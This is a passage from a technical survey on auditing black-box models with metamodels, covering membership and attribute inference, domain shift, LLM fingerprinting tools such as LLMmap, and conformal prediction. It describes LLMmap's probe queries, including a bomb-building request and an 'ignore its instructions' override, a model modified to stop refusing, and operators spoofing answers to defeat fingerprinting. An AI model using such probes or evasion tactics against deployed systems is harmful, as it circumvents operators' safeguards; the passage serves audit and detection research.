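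There is still little evidence that detectors find flaws nobody planted. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with an answer key in view and were then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. The models had not been fine-tuned to give false answers. On most of the larger models, one kind of probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest answers. These figures are based on a specific threshold, so they are closer to what an auditor needs than an AUC is. But the probe reads internal activations, so an auditor with only black-box access could not use it.

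## Reducing the gap through models, queries and weights

Ordinary domain adaptation compares a labelled sample from one population with an unlabelled sample from another. A single black box gives the investigator a sample of one from the second population, which is too small to estimate a density. The investigator still controls which example models to train, which queries to send and how the metamodel uses the answers, so most practical remedies change those choices.

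### What many queries to one model can replace

More queries give a fuller description of the target. Repeating a prompt shows how a language model's answers vary, and a new prompt adds a coordinate to z. Two model families that look alike on ten queries may be easy to tell apart on a hundred.

Queries cannot show how common such a target is, or whether its answers indicate the same properties as they did among the training models. They also cannot replace training models. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, adding queries lowered the failure rate, but only to a minimum that depended on the number of labelled models. Kennen-io's accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 queries, but both kennen-io and kennen-o were still improving at 5,000 training models.

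Membership inference is an exception because each example pairs a record with a model. One black box therefore supplies as many unlabelled examples as the attacker has records, which is why quantile regression can learn from a single target. For a property of the whole model, such as whether it uses dropout, each model supplies only one example.

### More models of the same kind, or more kinds of model

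Suri and colleagues tested the effect of adding more shadow models of the same kind, rather than new kinds, to their distribution-inference attack. They raised the number in each group from 5 to 400. When the shadow models had the target's architecture, accuracy at inferring the share of women in the census data rose from 73.0% to 89.7%, and accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose from 73.9% to 89.2%.

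Using more models did not make up for using a different kind from the target. A metamodel trained on fifty linear models per group identified the share of women in a two-layer perceptron's training data only 56.6% of the time, much less often than one trained on five perceptrons per group.

*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of variety. Its classifier, LT-MIA, infers whether a text was in a language model's fine-tuning data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it compares the model's predictions with those of the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. The researchers fine-tuned ten transformers on each of three text collections, which gave 30 combinations of model and dataset where they knew which texts had been used for fine-tuning.

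They then held the amount of training data at 18,000 samples and changed only its variety. A classifier trained on one combination had an AUC of 0.796 on unfamiliar combinations. Training on 600 samples from each of the 30 combinations raised this to 0.860. On new texts from familiar combinations, the AUC fell from 0.998 to about 0.86. Variety therefore narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations from 20.2 points to 0.2, but about two-thirds of the narrowing came from worse results on the familiar ones.

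Ilić and colleagues think variety filters out the quirks of individual models, such as how they divide text into tokens. The test varied models and datasets together, so it doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. More data also helped. The full classifier, trained on 540,000 samples from the same 30 combinations, reached 0.925 on held-out combinations. If the two tests used the same targets, using thirty times as much data improved performance as much as using thirty times as many combinations.

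LT-MIA also worked on three models that are not standard transformers. Its AUC was 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV-4 and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma, compared with an average of 0.908 on seven unfamiliar transformers. This is strong evidence that the signal transfers across architectures, but it does not show that no accuracy was lost in the transfer, because these targets were easier. Thresholding the target's loss, which involves no training, gave 0.867 on Mamba and 0.622 on transformers. One likely reason is that the researchers updated all the weights of the three new models, but trained only small add-on matrices for several of the transformers. Restricting the comparison to fully fine-tuned transformers of similar size narrowed the gap in LT-MIA's average AUC only from 4.9 to 4.3 points, so other causes must contribute.

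The best evidence that variety helps a metamodel infer attributes is that *DREAM* reported higher accuracy with a wider range of networks, although the targets changed as well. Jumbo learning applies the same idea to backdoors by drawing triggers at random. The investigator should also cross attributes with families, so that every family contains networks with and without dropout. Otherwise, a new family adds a confounder as well as variety.

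### Narrowing the population in two stages

A metamodel trained on a wide population of models has to work for every family in it. The alternative is to identify the target's family first, train new shadow models within that family, and fit a second metamodel to those. The new models should still vary in everything that remains unknown about the target. Shokri and colleagues used an easier version of this approach, training their shadow models on the same cloud service as the target.

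The first stage probably doesn't need to find the exact architecture. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) describes an attack that worked about as well when the shadow models had a related architecture, such as a WideResNet for a ResNet target, as when they had the target's own. Choosing the wrong architecture family can weaken an attack, as it did for those that Pradhan and colleagues tested.

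Oh and colleagues came close to a full test when they used kennen-o to infer which family of ImageNet classifiers the target belonged to, then made adversarial images for that family. But in the second stage they used existing networks, and they used them to fool the target rather than to infer another attribute.

Their results also include a case in which narrowing to the target's family hurts. Images designed against other ResNets fooled a ResNet 87% of the time, compared with 75% for images designed against one network from each family. For SqueezeNet, images designed against the same family succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 70% for those designed against one network from each family. The SqueezeNet family has only two members, so with one as the target, only one was left for designing the images. Training new shadow models would solve this problem, but a thousand more digit classifiers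 at five minutes each would take about three and a half days.

Narrowing helps only if the first stage identifies the target's model type often enough. Suri and colleagues' census grid allows a rough estimate of how often, assuming the four model types are equally common among targets. An attacker who always uses three-layer perceptrons averages 82.6% accuracy. One who always matches the target's type averages 89.7%, and one who always picks a wrong type at random averages 76.5%. Narrowing therefore beats always using three-layer perceptrons if the first stage is right more than about 46% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, as kennen-o was on ImageNet families, the average would be 88.4%.

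This calculation covers one dataset and assumes that the target belongs to one of the four types. If the target belongs to none of them, the first stage still assigns it to one, and the second stage trains a population of models based on that wrong assignment.

### How the discriminative factorization ranks queries

The investigator can also look for queries that separate the attribute values better. Helm and colleagues offer a theory of which queries do so, for any models whose answers can be turned into numbers. They first define a distance between two models f and f′ on a set Q of m queries:

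$$d_Q(f,f')=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{q\in Q}d_P^2\bigl(P_f(q),P_{f'}(q)\bigr)}$$

A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and P_f(q) is the distribution of the vectors for model f's answers to query q. The distance d_P compares two such distributions. If each model always gives the same answer to a query, d_P is the distance between the two answers' vectors. Multidimensional scaling, a standard method, then places every model at a point in a low-dimensional space so that the distances between points match d_Q, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the attribute from the points.

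The discriminative factorization splits the difference between two models' answers into r directions:

$$d_P^2\bigl(P_f(q),P_{f'}(q)\bigr)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

Here φ_ℓ is how much the two models differ in direction ℓ, and α_ℓ(q) is how strongly query q exposes that difference. The zero set of direction ℓ contains the queries with α_ℓ(q) = 0, which reveal nothing about that difference. The zero-set probability, ρ_ℓ, is the chance that a randomly drawn query falls into this set.

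All m independent queries miss direction ℓ with probability ρ_ℓ to the power m. Adding these probabilities over the directions limits the chance that the queries miss any of them. For an attribute with two equally common values, this leads to

$$\Pr\Bigl[\inf_h L(h,Q)\ge 0.5\Bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m}+\gamma(n)$$

The left side is the probability that even the best classifier h on these points does no better than guessing. The term γ(n) covers the risk of having too few labelled models, and goes to zero as their number n grows. With five directions and ρ = 0.7 for each, 13 queries bring the sum below 5%, but γ(n) can still be large. One simulation with ten directions had 1,024 possible types of model but only 100 labelled examples, and no number of queries helped.

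### An experiment with 100 adapters

Helm and colleagues tested this on their 100 fine-tuned models, all adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained each adapter on 500 questions and answers. Questions about politics and government made up between 10% and 100% of the training data for half the adapters and were absent for the other half. The metamodel had to predict which half an adapter belonged to.

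Questions about politics worked best. A random forest trained on 70 adapters and tested on 30 was right 70% of the time with one political question, 80% with ten and 88% with a hundred. With trivia questions on unrelated subjects, it made more errors but still did better than guessing, so few queries belong strictly to a zero set (queries that don't help the classification).

An investigator may not know which subject to ask about. Helm and colleagues estimated α without using the models' labels, from a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models. They estimated that the task had one direction and that ρ, the chance that a random query misses it, was 0.48, so five random queries would all miss it only about 2.5% of the time. They used the estimate to sort political from unrelated questions with a balanced accuracy of 71%, and the selected questions gave fewer errors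 than a random mixture.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled models and the target model come from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition because all the adapters shared a base model, a training recipe and a pool of documents. The other two tasks, on hidden instructions and access to restricted documents, also each used a single base model.

Every part of the argument can fail when the target is unlike the labelled models. A query that separates the classes among Qwen adapters may not help classify another model, and γ(n) shrinks only when the additional labelled models resemble the target. The selection method would also need care in a mixed population, because it finds the queries on which the example models differ most. Politics was the main designed difference among these adapters, but among models from several families the largest difference might well be the family.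 A query that reveals both the family and the attribute could even make the transfer worse.

### Why optimised queries may extrapolate better

With its optimised images, kennen-io kept more of its accuracy on unfamiliar digit classifiers than kennen-o did with ordinary images, but Oh and colleagues did not establish why. On familiar networks, kennen-io beat kennen-o for each of 100 random sets of ordinary images, so its advantage there did not depend on which ordinary images kennen-o used.

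One explanation is that optimising the images strengthens the signal by widening the gap that an attribute causes in the outputs. An unfamiliar depth or optimiser would then have to move the outputs further before predictions went wrong. In the entropy example, doubling the gap between networks with and without dropout would raise accuracy on deep networks from 53% to 92%, if depth still added the same amount. The plots by Oh and colleagues fit this account, because networks with different filter sizes, and those with and without max pooling, form clearer clusters when they receive the optimised images.

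A second possibility is that ordinary digits reveal little about a network's design, because training pushes every network towards the same answer on them. Strange images would then show more of the differences between designs. Neither account explains why the answers to optimised images would depend less on the splitting attribute. To find out, a researcher could measure how much each query's answers change with the attribute and how much they change with depth or optimiser. The training objective rewards only the first kind of change, so any resistance to unfamiliar values is a side effect.

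The kennen-io method first trains the metamodel on fixed images "to improve stability against covariate shift", before it starts changing the images. This warm start addresses only the shift in the training models' outputs caused by changing the images, so it doesn't help with a target unlike those models. It probably also improves the images, since an untrained metamodel gives no useful indication of how to change a pixel, but Oh and colleagues don't report results without it.

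### The derivation of importance weighting

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, leaves the models and queries alone and changes how much each training model counts. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, set out the derivation. Let L be the loss of a metamodel h. Its expected loss on the targets is

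$$R_q(h)=\int\sum_a L(h(z),a)\,q(a\mid z)\,q(z)\,dz$$

If q(a|z) = p(a|z), the investigator can substitute one for the other, then multiply and divide by p(z):

$$R_q(h)=\int\sum_a L(h(z),a)\,p(a\mid z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,p(z)\,dz=\mathbb E_p\bigl[w(z)\,L(h(z),a)\bigr],\qquad w(z)=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The last expression is an average over training models, each weighted by how much more common its answers are among targets than among training models. An investigator can minimise it without any labelled targets.

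The substitution in the derivation requires that a given set of answers implies the same attribute probabilities in both populations. The division requires overlapping support, meaning that p(z) is above zero wherever q(z) is.

Even when both hold, the investigator has to estimate w. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), no efficient method solves the problem in general, so every practical method relies on some regularity in the densities or in the function being averaged.

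### How weighting shrinks the training set

Uneven weights also waste data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 100 of 5,000 training models have weight 10 and the other 4,900 have weight 0.1. The weights add up to 1,490 and their squares to 10,049, so the effective sample size, n_eff, is 1,490² / 10,049, or about 221. The 5,000 weighted models therefore give about the same statistical benefit as 221 equally weighted ones. Multiplying every weight by the same constant would not change n_eff.

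Maia Polo and Vicente adapt an earlier bound on the gap between weighted training error and target error. The bound scales inversely with the square root of the effective fraction, which is 4.4% here, so it is nearly five times as loose as with equal weights. They also prove that adding features cannot raise the effective fraction of the population.

An invented case shows how fast it can fall. If the answers follow bell curves with the same spread σ in both populations, and the targets' average is δ higher, the effective fraction is

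$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-\delta^2/\sigma^2}$$

A shift of one standard deviation leaves 1,839 of 5,000 models, a shift of two leaves 92, and a shift of three leaves less than one. Small shifts add up across independent outputs. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of ten outputs leaves 410 models, and the same shift in each of a hundred leaves practically none. The 1,000 outputs that kennen-o takes as input are far from independent, so the real loss would be smaller, but weighting on raw outputs is still unpromising.

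Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. For metamodels, this can discard an output that reveals a network's depth. Shallow and deep networks may then look alike even though the same answers imply different attributes in each. In that case, the reduction improves the overlap by breaking the first condition.

Softening the weights also limits the damage. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising each weight to a power, where a smaller exponent weakens the correction and reduces variance. Taking square roots in the example raises the effective sample size from 221 to about 2,336, but lowers the 100 most relevant models' share of the total weight from 67% to 17%. The best exponent depends on unknown features of the problem, including how severe the shift is. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate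 Shift* (2026) justifies softening the weights and cutting off the largest ones by showing that a large average squared weight means a small effective sample.

With a single target, only p(a|z) at that target's own z matters, so the ideal weights would count only the training models whose answers nearly match the target's. This is a nearest-neighbour lookup. It requires no density estimate, but it needs the same two conditions, and the effective sample size is the number of close neighbours.

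### Adaptation with several unlabelled targets

An auditor of an online model store may have hundreds of unlabelled targets from one source, enough to begin estimating q. A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the targets' answers from the training models' answers. If both groups are equally large and the classifier gives probability c(z) to "target", the weight is c(z) / (1 − c(z)). But with 1,000 outputs and only 20 targets, a flexible classifier would separate the groups perfectly, making the weights useless.

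Label shift asks less of the data. As *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains, the weight then depends on the label alone, q(a)/p(a), so the auditor has to estimate only how common each attribute value is. Suppose a metamodel reports dropout for 95% of networks that use it and 5% of those that do not, and reports it for 70 of 100 targets. The share π of targets with dropout satisfies

$$0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.70$$

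and is therefore about 72%, with a standard error of 5 points. With one target, the reported share can only be 0% or 100%, and the equation returns −6% or 106%. The method also fails if the targets' networks behave differently from the training networks with the same label. For attributes on a continuous scale, *Learning under Target Shift* describes estimation of the weights as comparatively underexplored.

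Having several targets can help even when the relation has changed, if the change is simple. In the entropy example, an auditor who does not know the baseline for deep networks can subtract each group's own average instead. This restores the original accuracy if half the networks in each group use dropout. If nine in ten targets use it, their average is too high and accuracy is only 72%. With only one target, the average is that target's own value, so subtracting it always leaves zero.

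### Ranks, normalised outputs and reference models

Transforming the outputs can remove some of the effects of an unfamiliar model, even when there is only one target. For example, if a new dataset makes every network less confident without changing the order of its answers, a metamodel that uses only the ranks will be unaffected. The investigator chooses the transformation in advance, so it requires no sample of targets.

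In Oh and colleagues' tests on familiar networks, using rankings reduced kennen-o's gain over chance by about a tenth, and certain attributes accounted for most of the loss. Accuracy on the activation function fell from 80.6% to 63.7%, but detection of ensembles rose from 54.0% to 62.4%. They report no results for rankings on an extrapolated split, so it is unknown whether rankings help with unfamiliar networks.

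LT-MIA uses both ranks and normalised values. It subtracts the largest value from each group of logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and rescales the ranks by the model's vocabulary size. Ilić and colleagues did not test these steps in isolation, but they did shuffle groups of features to test how much the classifier relies on comparisons with the pretrained reference model. Shuffling the comparisons reduced the classifier's performance most on all four kinds of architecture.

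Comparing two simpler attacks isolates the effect of a reference model. One thresholds the target model's loss on a text, and the other subtracts the reference model's loss on the same text before thresholding.

| Target models | AUC, loss alone | AUC, reference subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven transformers | 0.622 | 0.760 |
| Mamba | 0.867 | 0.892 |
| RWKV-4 | 0.786 | 0.915 |
| RecurrentGemma | 0.860 | 0.800 |

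The reference improved results on three of the four models but worsened them on RecurrentGemma, so adding a baseline doesn't always help. It also helps less when the reference model has already been trained on the text. LT-MIA's AUC was only 0.781 for a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which were probably in Llama-2-7B's pretraining data.

These results provide little evidence about offsets between models. Each AUC measures how well texts are ranked for a single target, so it would not fall if that target's loss were higher by the same amount on every text. The reference improves the AUC by removing differences in difficulty between texts. Correcting an offset between models would require a baseline for the target itself. LT-MIA gets one from a pretrained model with the target's architecture, and it needs full access to both models' logits. Ilić and colleagues acknowledge that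 these requirements rule out closed commercial services.

### Which remedy suits which shift

The gains in the last column come from different tasks and measures, so they are not comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Shift it can repair | Data it needs | Tested gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More models of the same kind | None; it reduces ordinary sampling error | More labelled models | Suri and colleagues: 73.0% to 89.7% with 400 instead of 5 shadow models per group, matching architecture |
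| More kinds of model | Missing support or a changed relation, if the new kinds resemble the target | Labelled models of many kinds | Ilić and colleagues: AUC 0.796 to 0.860 on unfamiliar combinations, same number of samples |
| Two-stage narrowing | Missing support or a changed relation due to the family, if the family is a known one | A family classifier, then new shadow models | Oh and colleagues: attack success 82.2% to 85.7%, using existing networks; no test with new ones |
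| Queries chosen by factorization | None by itself; it strengthens the signal among familiar models | Labelled models' answers to trial queries | Helm and colleagues: fewer errors than random queries, familiar models only |
| Optimised queries | Uncertain; perhaps small changes in the relation | Gradients through the training models | Oh and colleagues: 3.6 to 5.8 points of normalised accuracy |
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift with overlapping support | Many unlabelled targets | No metamodel test in these studies |
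| Weighting by label frequency | Label shift | Known frequencies or many unlabelled targets | No metamodel test in these studies |
| Ranked outputs | A changed relation, if the order of the answers is unaffected | Nothing extra | Oh and colleagues: a loss of 3.7 points on familiar networks; no test on unfamiliar ones |
| Subtracting a reference model | A changed relation, if the reference shares the change | The target's pretrained ancestor | Ilić and colleagues: AUC up by 0.025 to 0.138 on three kinds of architecture, down by 0.060 on one |
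| Adversarial alignment | A changed relation between datasets, if the target's dataset behaves like the sources | Labelled models from several datasets | *DREAM*: 2.8 to 8.2 points over a plain metamodel |

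## Recognising a target outside the training population

Each remedy suits particular kinds of target, so an investigator first needs to know whether the target resembles the training models at all. The metamodel's own confidence is a poor guide. A classifier like kennen-o's reader computes a score s_k for every listed value k and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(z)=\frac{e^{s_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(z)}}$$

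The metamodel assigns probabilities only to the listed values, so they add up to 1 even when the true value is missing. A probability of 99% means that one value fits the black-box model's answers much better than the others on the list, but it may still fit badly.

A metamodel can become more confident as the target becomes less like the networks it was trained on. In the invented entropy example, the metamodel trained on shallow networks gives odds of about 270,000 to 1 that a target uses dropout when its entropy is 0.20, the average for shallow networks with dropout. At 0.40, ten standard deviations higher, the odds exceed 10²⁷ to 1, although no training network had an entropy close to that.

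Closed-set inference assumes that the target's true value is on the metamodel's list of possible answers. Open-set inference drops this assumption, so it needs a way to reject targets whose value is not listed. A researcher can add a "none of these" label and train the metamodel on examples of unlisted models, but the label then works reliably only for unlisted models similar to those examples.

### How LLMmap identifies a language model

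Pasquini and colleagues built a closed-set and an open-set version of LLMmap, which identifies the language model behind an application. Both versions send the same eight queries, which the team chose from a pool of about 50 by repeatedly adding the query that raised accuracy most. One asks how to build a bomb, because models word their refusals differently. Others ask for the size of the training data, mix three languages in one greeting, or tell the model to ignore its instructions and say who created it. A false answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently, as when OpenChat 3.5 claims to be ChatGPT.

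An operator can alter a model's answers by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see), sampling more randomly, or retrieving documents for each question. Pasquini and colleagues therefore queried each of 42 models under 75 combinations of such settings, and tested LLMmap on system prompts and templates absent from its training data. LLMmap uses a pretrained text encoder to turn the queries and answers into vectors, and a small transformer to combine them.

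The closed-set version of LLMmap has one output per model, while the open-set version produces a signature of 384 numbers. The open-set version is trained to produce similar signatures for the same model under different settings and dissimilar signatures for different models. LLMmap identifies a target by finding the most similar signature in a database. Anyone with access to a new model can query it and add its signature without retraining LLMmap.

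| Test | Model used in training | Signature in database | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, 42 models | yes | not needed | 95.35% |
| Open-set, 42 models | yes | yes | 91.07% |
| Open-set, each model left out of training in turn | no | yes | 81.26% |
| Open-set, ten newer models | no | yes | 81.69% |
| Deciding whether a model has an entry, same ten models | no | in half the cases | 82.30% |

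Guessing would be right about 2% of the time in the first four rows and 50% in the last. Leaving a model out of training lowers the open-set version's accuracy by about ten points. Whether training included other models from the same family made little difference. Accuracy averaged 82.0% on five newer models from families absent from training and 81.4% on five with relatives in training, perhaps because relatives in the database are also easy to confuse with the target.

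In the third and fourth rows, somebody had already queried the model under its real name and stored the result. LLMmap can therefore identify models that its reader was not trained on, but only if somebody has already added them.

The last row reports the test for such models. Pasquini and colleagues found it unreliable to reject a target whenever its nearest stored signature was beyond a single cut-off distance, because typical distances vary from model to model. They instead trained a random forest on six statistics of the target's distances to all stored signatures, including their mean, minimum and variance. For half the training examples, they removed the correct signature from the database. The ten newer models were a harder and fairer test, because LLMmap's reader had still been trained on the models whose signatures were removed. Ten is a small sample, though, and the 82.30% is not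 broken down into false alarms and missed unknown models.

### Derived models and LeaFBench

Fine-tuning creates targets that are only partly new. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original's. The closest signature came from a version altered only to stop it refusing harmful requests, and the furthest came from a medical version whose output names OpenAI as its developer.

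Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, introduced LeaFBench to test whether a method can tell if a suspect model derives from a given source. The correct answer can be "no", so the task is open-set by design. The benchmark contains 149 versions of seven base models, made with 13 techniques such as fine-tuning, merging, reduced numerical precision and system prompts. Pairing each of 13 possible sources with every version gives 1,937 cases.

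The table combines results from two later studies. The last column is the share of derived pairs that a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | Access | Supervised | AUC | Derived pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | answers | yes | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| ZeroPrint | answers | no | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | answers | no | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| LLM DNA with a classifier | answers | yes | 0.806 | 29.2% |
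| REEF | internal activations | no | 0.896 | 63.4% |

LLMmap scored low partly because it was trained for a different purpose. Its training set gave several fine-tuned models different labels from their parents, so it learned to separate pairs that LeaFBench counts as related. It also used eight queries per model, while ZeroPrint and SetPrint used 200 responses.

Access to the weights makes the task much easier. *SELF* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.986 for a method that uses them and that found 97.9% of derived pairs at the same false-positive rate. The test covered only 65 LeaFBench models, but these were probably not much easier than the full set, since REEF scored 0.878 on them.

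### Fingerprints without a trained metamodel

ZeroPrint and SetPrint compare the source and suspect models directly, using a general-purpose text encoder, instead of training a classifier on known models. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) base ZeroPrint on the argument that a model's answers reveal little about its weights, because each layer compresses the information, and that the way answers change with the query preserves more. Their proof covers a single artificial neuron under an approximation, so for a whole language model it is only a motivation. ZeroPrint replaces a few words in a coding question with similar ones, estimates how the answers change, and compares the estimates for the two models.

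SetPrint, from Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, swaps neighbouring letters in five words of each query. Let r_i be the change in a model's average answer caused by alteration i, scaled to length 1. With K alterations, the similarity of source S and suspect T is

$$\tau=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl\langle r_i^S-\bar r^S,\;r_i^T-\bar r^T\bigr\rangle$$

Subtracting each model's mean change, r̄, removes the part common to all its changes. What remains is large when the same typo moves both models' answers in the same direction. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's changes so that they no longer matched the source's, the AUC fell to 0.494, about chance level.

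In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) identify a target model from among many candidates. They start with a question suited to the target's application, since a medical assistant may refuse to complete code. They put the same question to every candidate, ask each to continue the target's answer from a midpoint, and then ask the target and all the candidates a follow-up question. They predict that the target is the candidate whose answers are closest overall to the target's in wording and meaning. With 27 candidates, 12 of which served as targets under 18 system prompts, the method was right 80.6% of the time using three starting questions, and between 56% and 66% using one.

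LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test with stored fingerprints collected under one general system prompt. With fingerprints from the other 17 prompts and only 12 candidates, it scored 57.4%. Having fewer candidates made the second task easier, but the gap suggests that a fingerprint database also has a training population, and that it should include varied system prompts as well as varied models.

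Methods without a trained metamodel do not have to generalise from old models to new ones, but the investigator still needs access to the new model, or to its source, for comparison. The evidence on fine-tuned models is mixed. AdaptPrint traced them to their source in 8 of 12 trials, but these covered only two models at six sampling settings each. On LeaFBench, SetPrint missed about 60% of derived pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The supervised LLM DNA classifier had a higher AUC but found fewer pairs at that rate. Han and colleagues do not say how they split the models to train that classifier, so its results may have benefited from related models appearing in both the training and test sets.

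Direct comparison is also narrower, because it can suggest only which known model a target is or descends from. It cannot show whether an unknown network uses dropout unless the network matches one whose training is documented.

### Distance from the training population

Some checks work with any metamodel. The simplest measures how far the target's answers lie from those of the training models. If the training answers have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

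$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training models vary little. An investigator can set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of distances for labelled models kept out of training, which flags 1% of familiar targets. Calculating the distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, but Σ has no inverse for kennen-o's 1,000 outputs because each group of ten probabilities adds up to 1. Dropping one probability from each group removes this obstacle, though the estimate of Σ may still be unstable with so many outputs.

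Pasquini and colleagues found that what counts as far depends on the model, which weakens any test based on a single distance. Li and colleagues had the same problem with similarity scores, so AdaptPrint accepts its best candidate only if that candidate's score beats the runner-up's by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unknown models, but also more correct identifications. Li and colleagues chose their recommended margins, 0.01 to 0.0125, using the same results they report, so performance on new targets may be worse. The rule can also reject a known model whose close relative is among the candidates, and accept an unknown model that resembles only one candidate.

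### Disagreement between metamodels

Another check is to train several metamodels, each on one domain, and compare their predictions for the target. If a metamodel trained on photo classifiers predicts that the target uses dropout and one trained on cartoon classifiers predicts that it does not, at least one is wrong, and the prediction depends on something that differs between the domains.

In the entropy example, disagreement between two metamodels does not distinguish the targets that one of them gets wrong from those it gets right. The metamodel trained on shallow networks has a threshold of 0.15, and the one trained on deep networks has a threshold of 0.23. They disagree about 93% of deep networks without dropout, which the shallow-trained metamodel gets wrong, and about 93% of shallow networks with dropout, which it gets right.

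On even deeper networks, the two metamodels can make the same wrong prediction. If depth adds 0.16 to entropy instead of 0.08, networks without dropout have an average entropy of 0.26, and both metamodels predict dropout for 93% of them. Agreement is therefore reassuring only when the target differs from the training models in roughly the way the training domains differ from each other.

### Conformal prediction sets

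Conformal prediction replaces the single prediction with a set of values that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The investigator keeps n labelled models, the calibration set, out of training. Each gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the metamodel gave to its true attribute value. For an error rate of α, the cut-off c is the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ when the scores run from smallest to largest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a target with answers z is

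$$C(z)=\{a:\;1-p_a(z)\le c\},\qquad \Pr[a^*\in C(z)]\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here a* is the true value. The guarantee holds even if the metamodel is poor, but the sets are then large. It holds on average over many targets, not for each type of target separately.

The guarantee requires the calibration models and the target to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 models is equally probable. The target's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls within the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. An extrapolated target is not exchangeable with the calibration models. If all the calibration networks have two or three layers and the target has four, the four-layer network can only come last in the sequence. Its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank, and may nearly always be among the highest.

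If the investigator in the entropy example uses many shallow networks to calibrate prediction sets for 90% coverage, the set contains "dropout" when the entropy is above 0.174 and "no dropout" when it is below 0.126, and is empty in between. It includes the correct answer for 90% of shallow networks but for only about 50% of deep ones, made up of nearly all those with dropout and 0.3% of those without. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% increases the figure for deep networks only to 59%.

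Empty sets give some warning, since 39% of deep networks without dropout receive one, compared with 10% of shallow networks. Almost all the other deep networks without dropout receive a set containing only "dropout", which is wrong but looks certain.

Weighting the calibration models by q(z)/p(z) can restore the coverage guarantee under covariate shift, but nobody can estimate that ratio from a single target. Another option is to calibrate on one model from each of G families that the metamodel never saw. The guarantee then holds for a target from a new family if that family is exchangeable with the calibration families. The highest coverage this method can guarantee without including every possible value in the prediction set is G/(G+1), which is 83% for five families and 90% for nine.

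### Ordinary outputs with a changed relation

The hardest targets to recognise are those whose outputs look like the training models' outputs but have a different relation to the attribute being predicted. In the entropy example, suppose the relation is reversed among the targets, so that networks with dropout average 0.10 and those without it average 0.20. If the two groups are equally large, the targets' entropies have exactly the same distribution as in training, but the metamodel is wrong 99.4% of the time.

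Any check on the outputs is a rule g that returns 1 to flag a set of answers and 0 to pass it. If the targets' answers have the same distribution as the training models' answers, then

$$\Pr_q[g(z)=1]=\int g(z)\,q(z)\,dz=\int g(z)\,p(z)\,dz=\Pr_p[g(z)=1]$$

The check therefore flags the reversed targets exactly as often as it falsely flags familiar ones. A distance cut-off that flags 1% of familiar networks also flags 1% of the reversed ones. The 90% conformal sets are still empty 10% of the time, but their coverage drops from 90% to almost zero. The same is true of disagreement between metamodels, which is why it could detect the deep networks without dropout only by also flagging shallow networks with dropout.

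Operators can deliberately create similar cases. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application that recognised typical answers to two kinds of LLMmap query and replaced them with answers from a randomly chosen model, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Each substitute came from a known model, so it would look ordinary by itself, but a mixture of several models' answers might stand out.

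The proof applies to a fixed set of queries. When the team switched to kinds of query that the application did not recognise, accuracy returned to close to what the original eight achieved without the defence. Other ways to expose a changed relation are to obtain labelled models of the new kind, inspect the weights, or test the prediction directly, for instance by searching for a backdoor's trigger.

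### The cost of abstaining

An auditor can refer doubtful targets to a person, but this is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes. Suppose LLMmap examines 1,000 applications, 50 of which use a model with no database entry. It identifies 91% of the others correctly, so it makes about 135 mistakes if it always answers. Suppose also that its test for missing entries is right 82.3% of the time, whether or not the model has an entry, and that false alarms are unrelated to misidentifications. The test then refers 209 applications and prevents 56 mistakes, so referral is worthwhile only if preventing one mistake justifies about 3.7 referrals. If half the applications used a model with no entry, preventing one mistake would take about 1.2 referrals.

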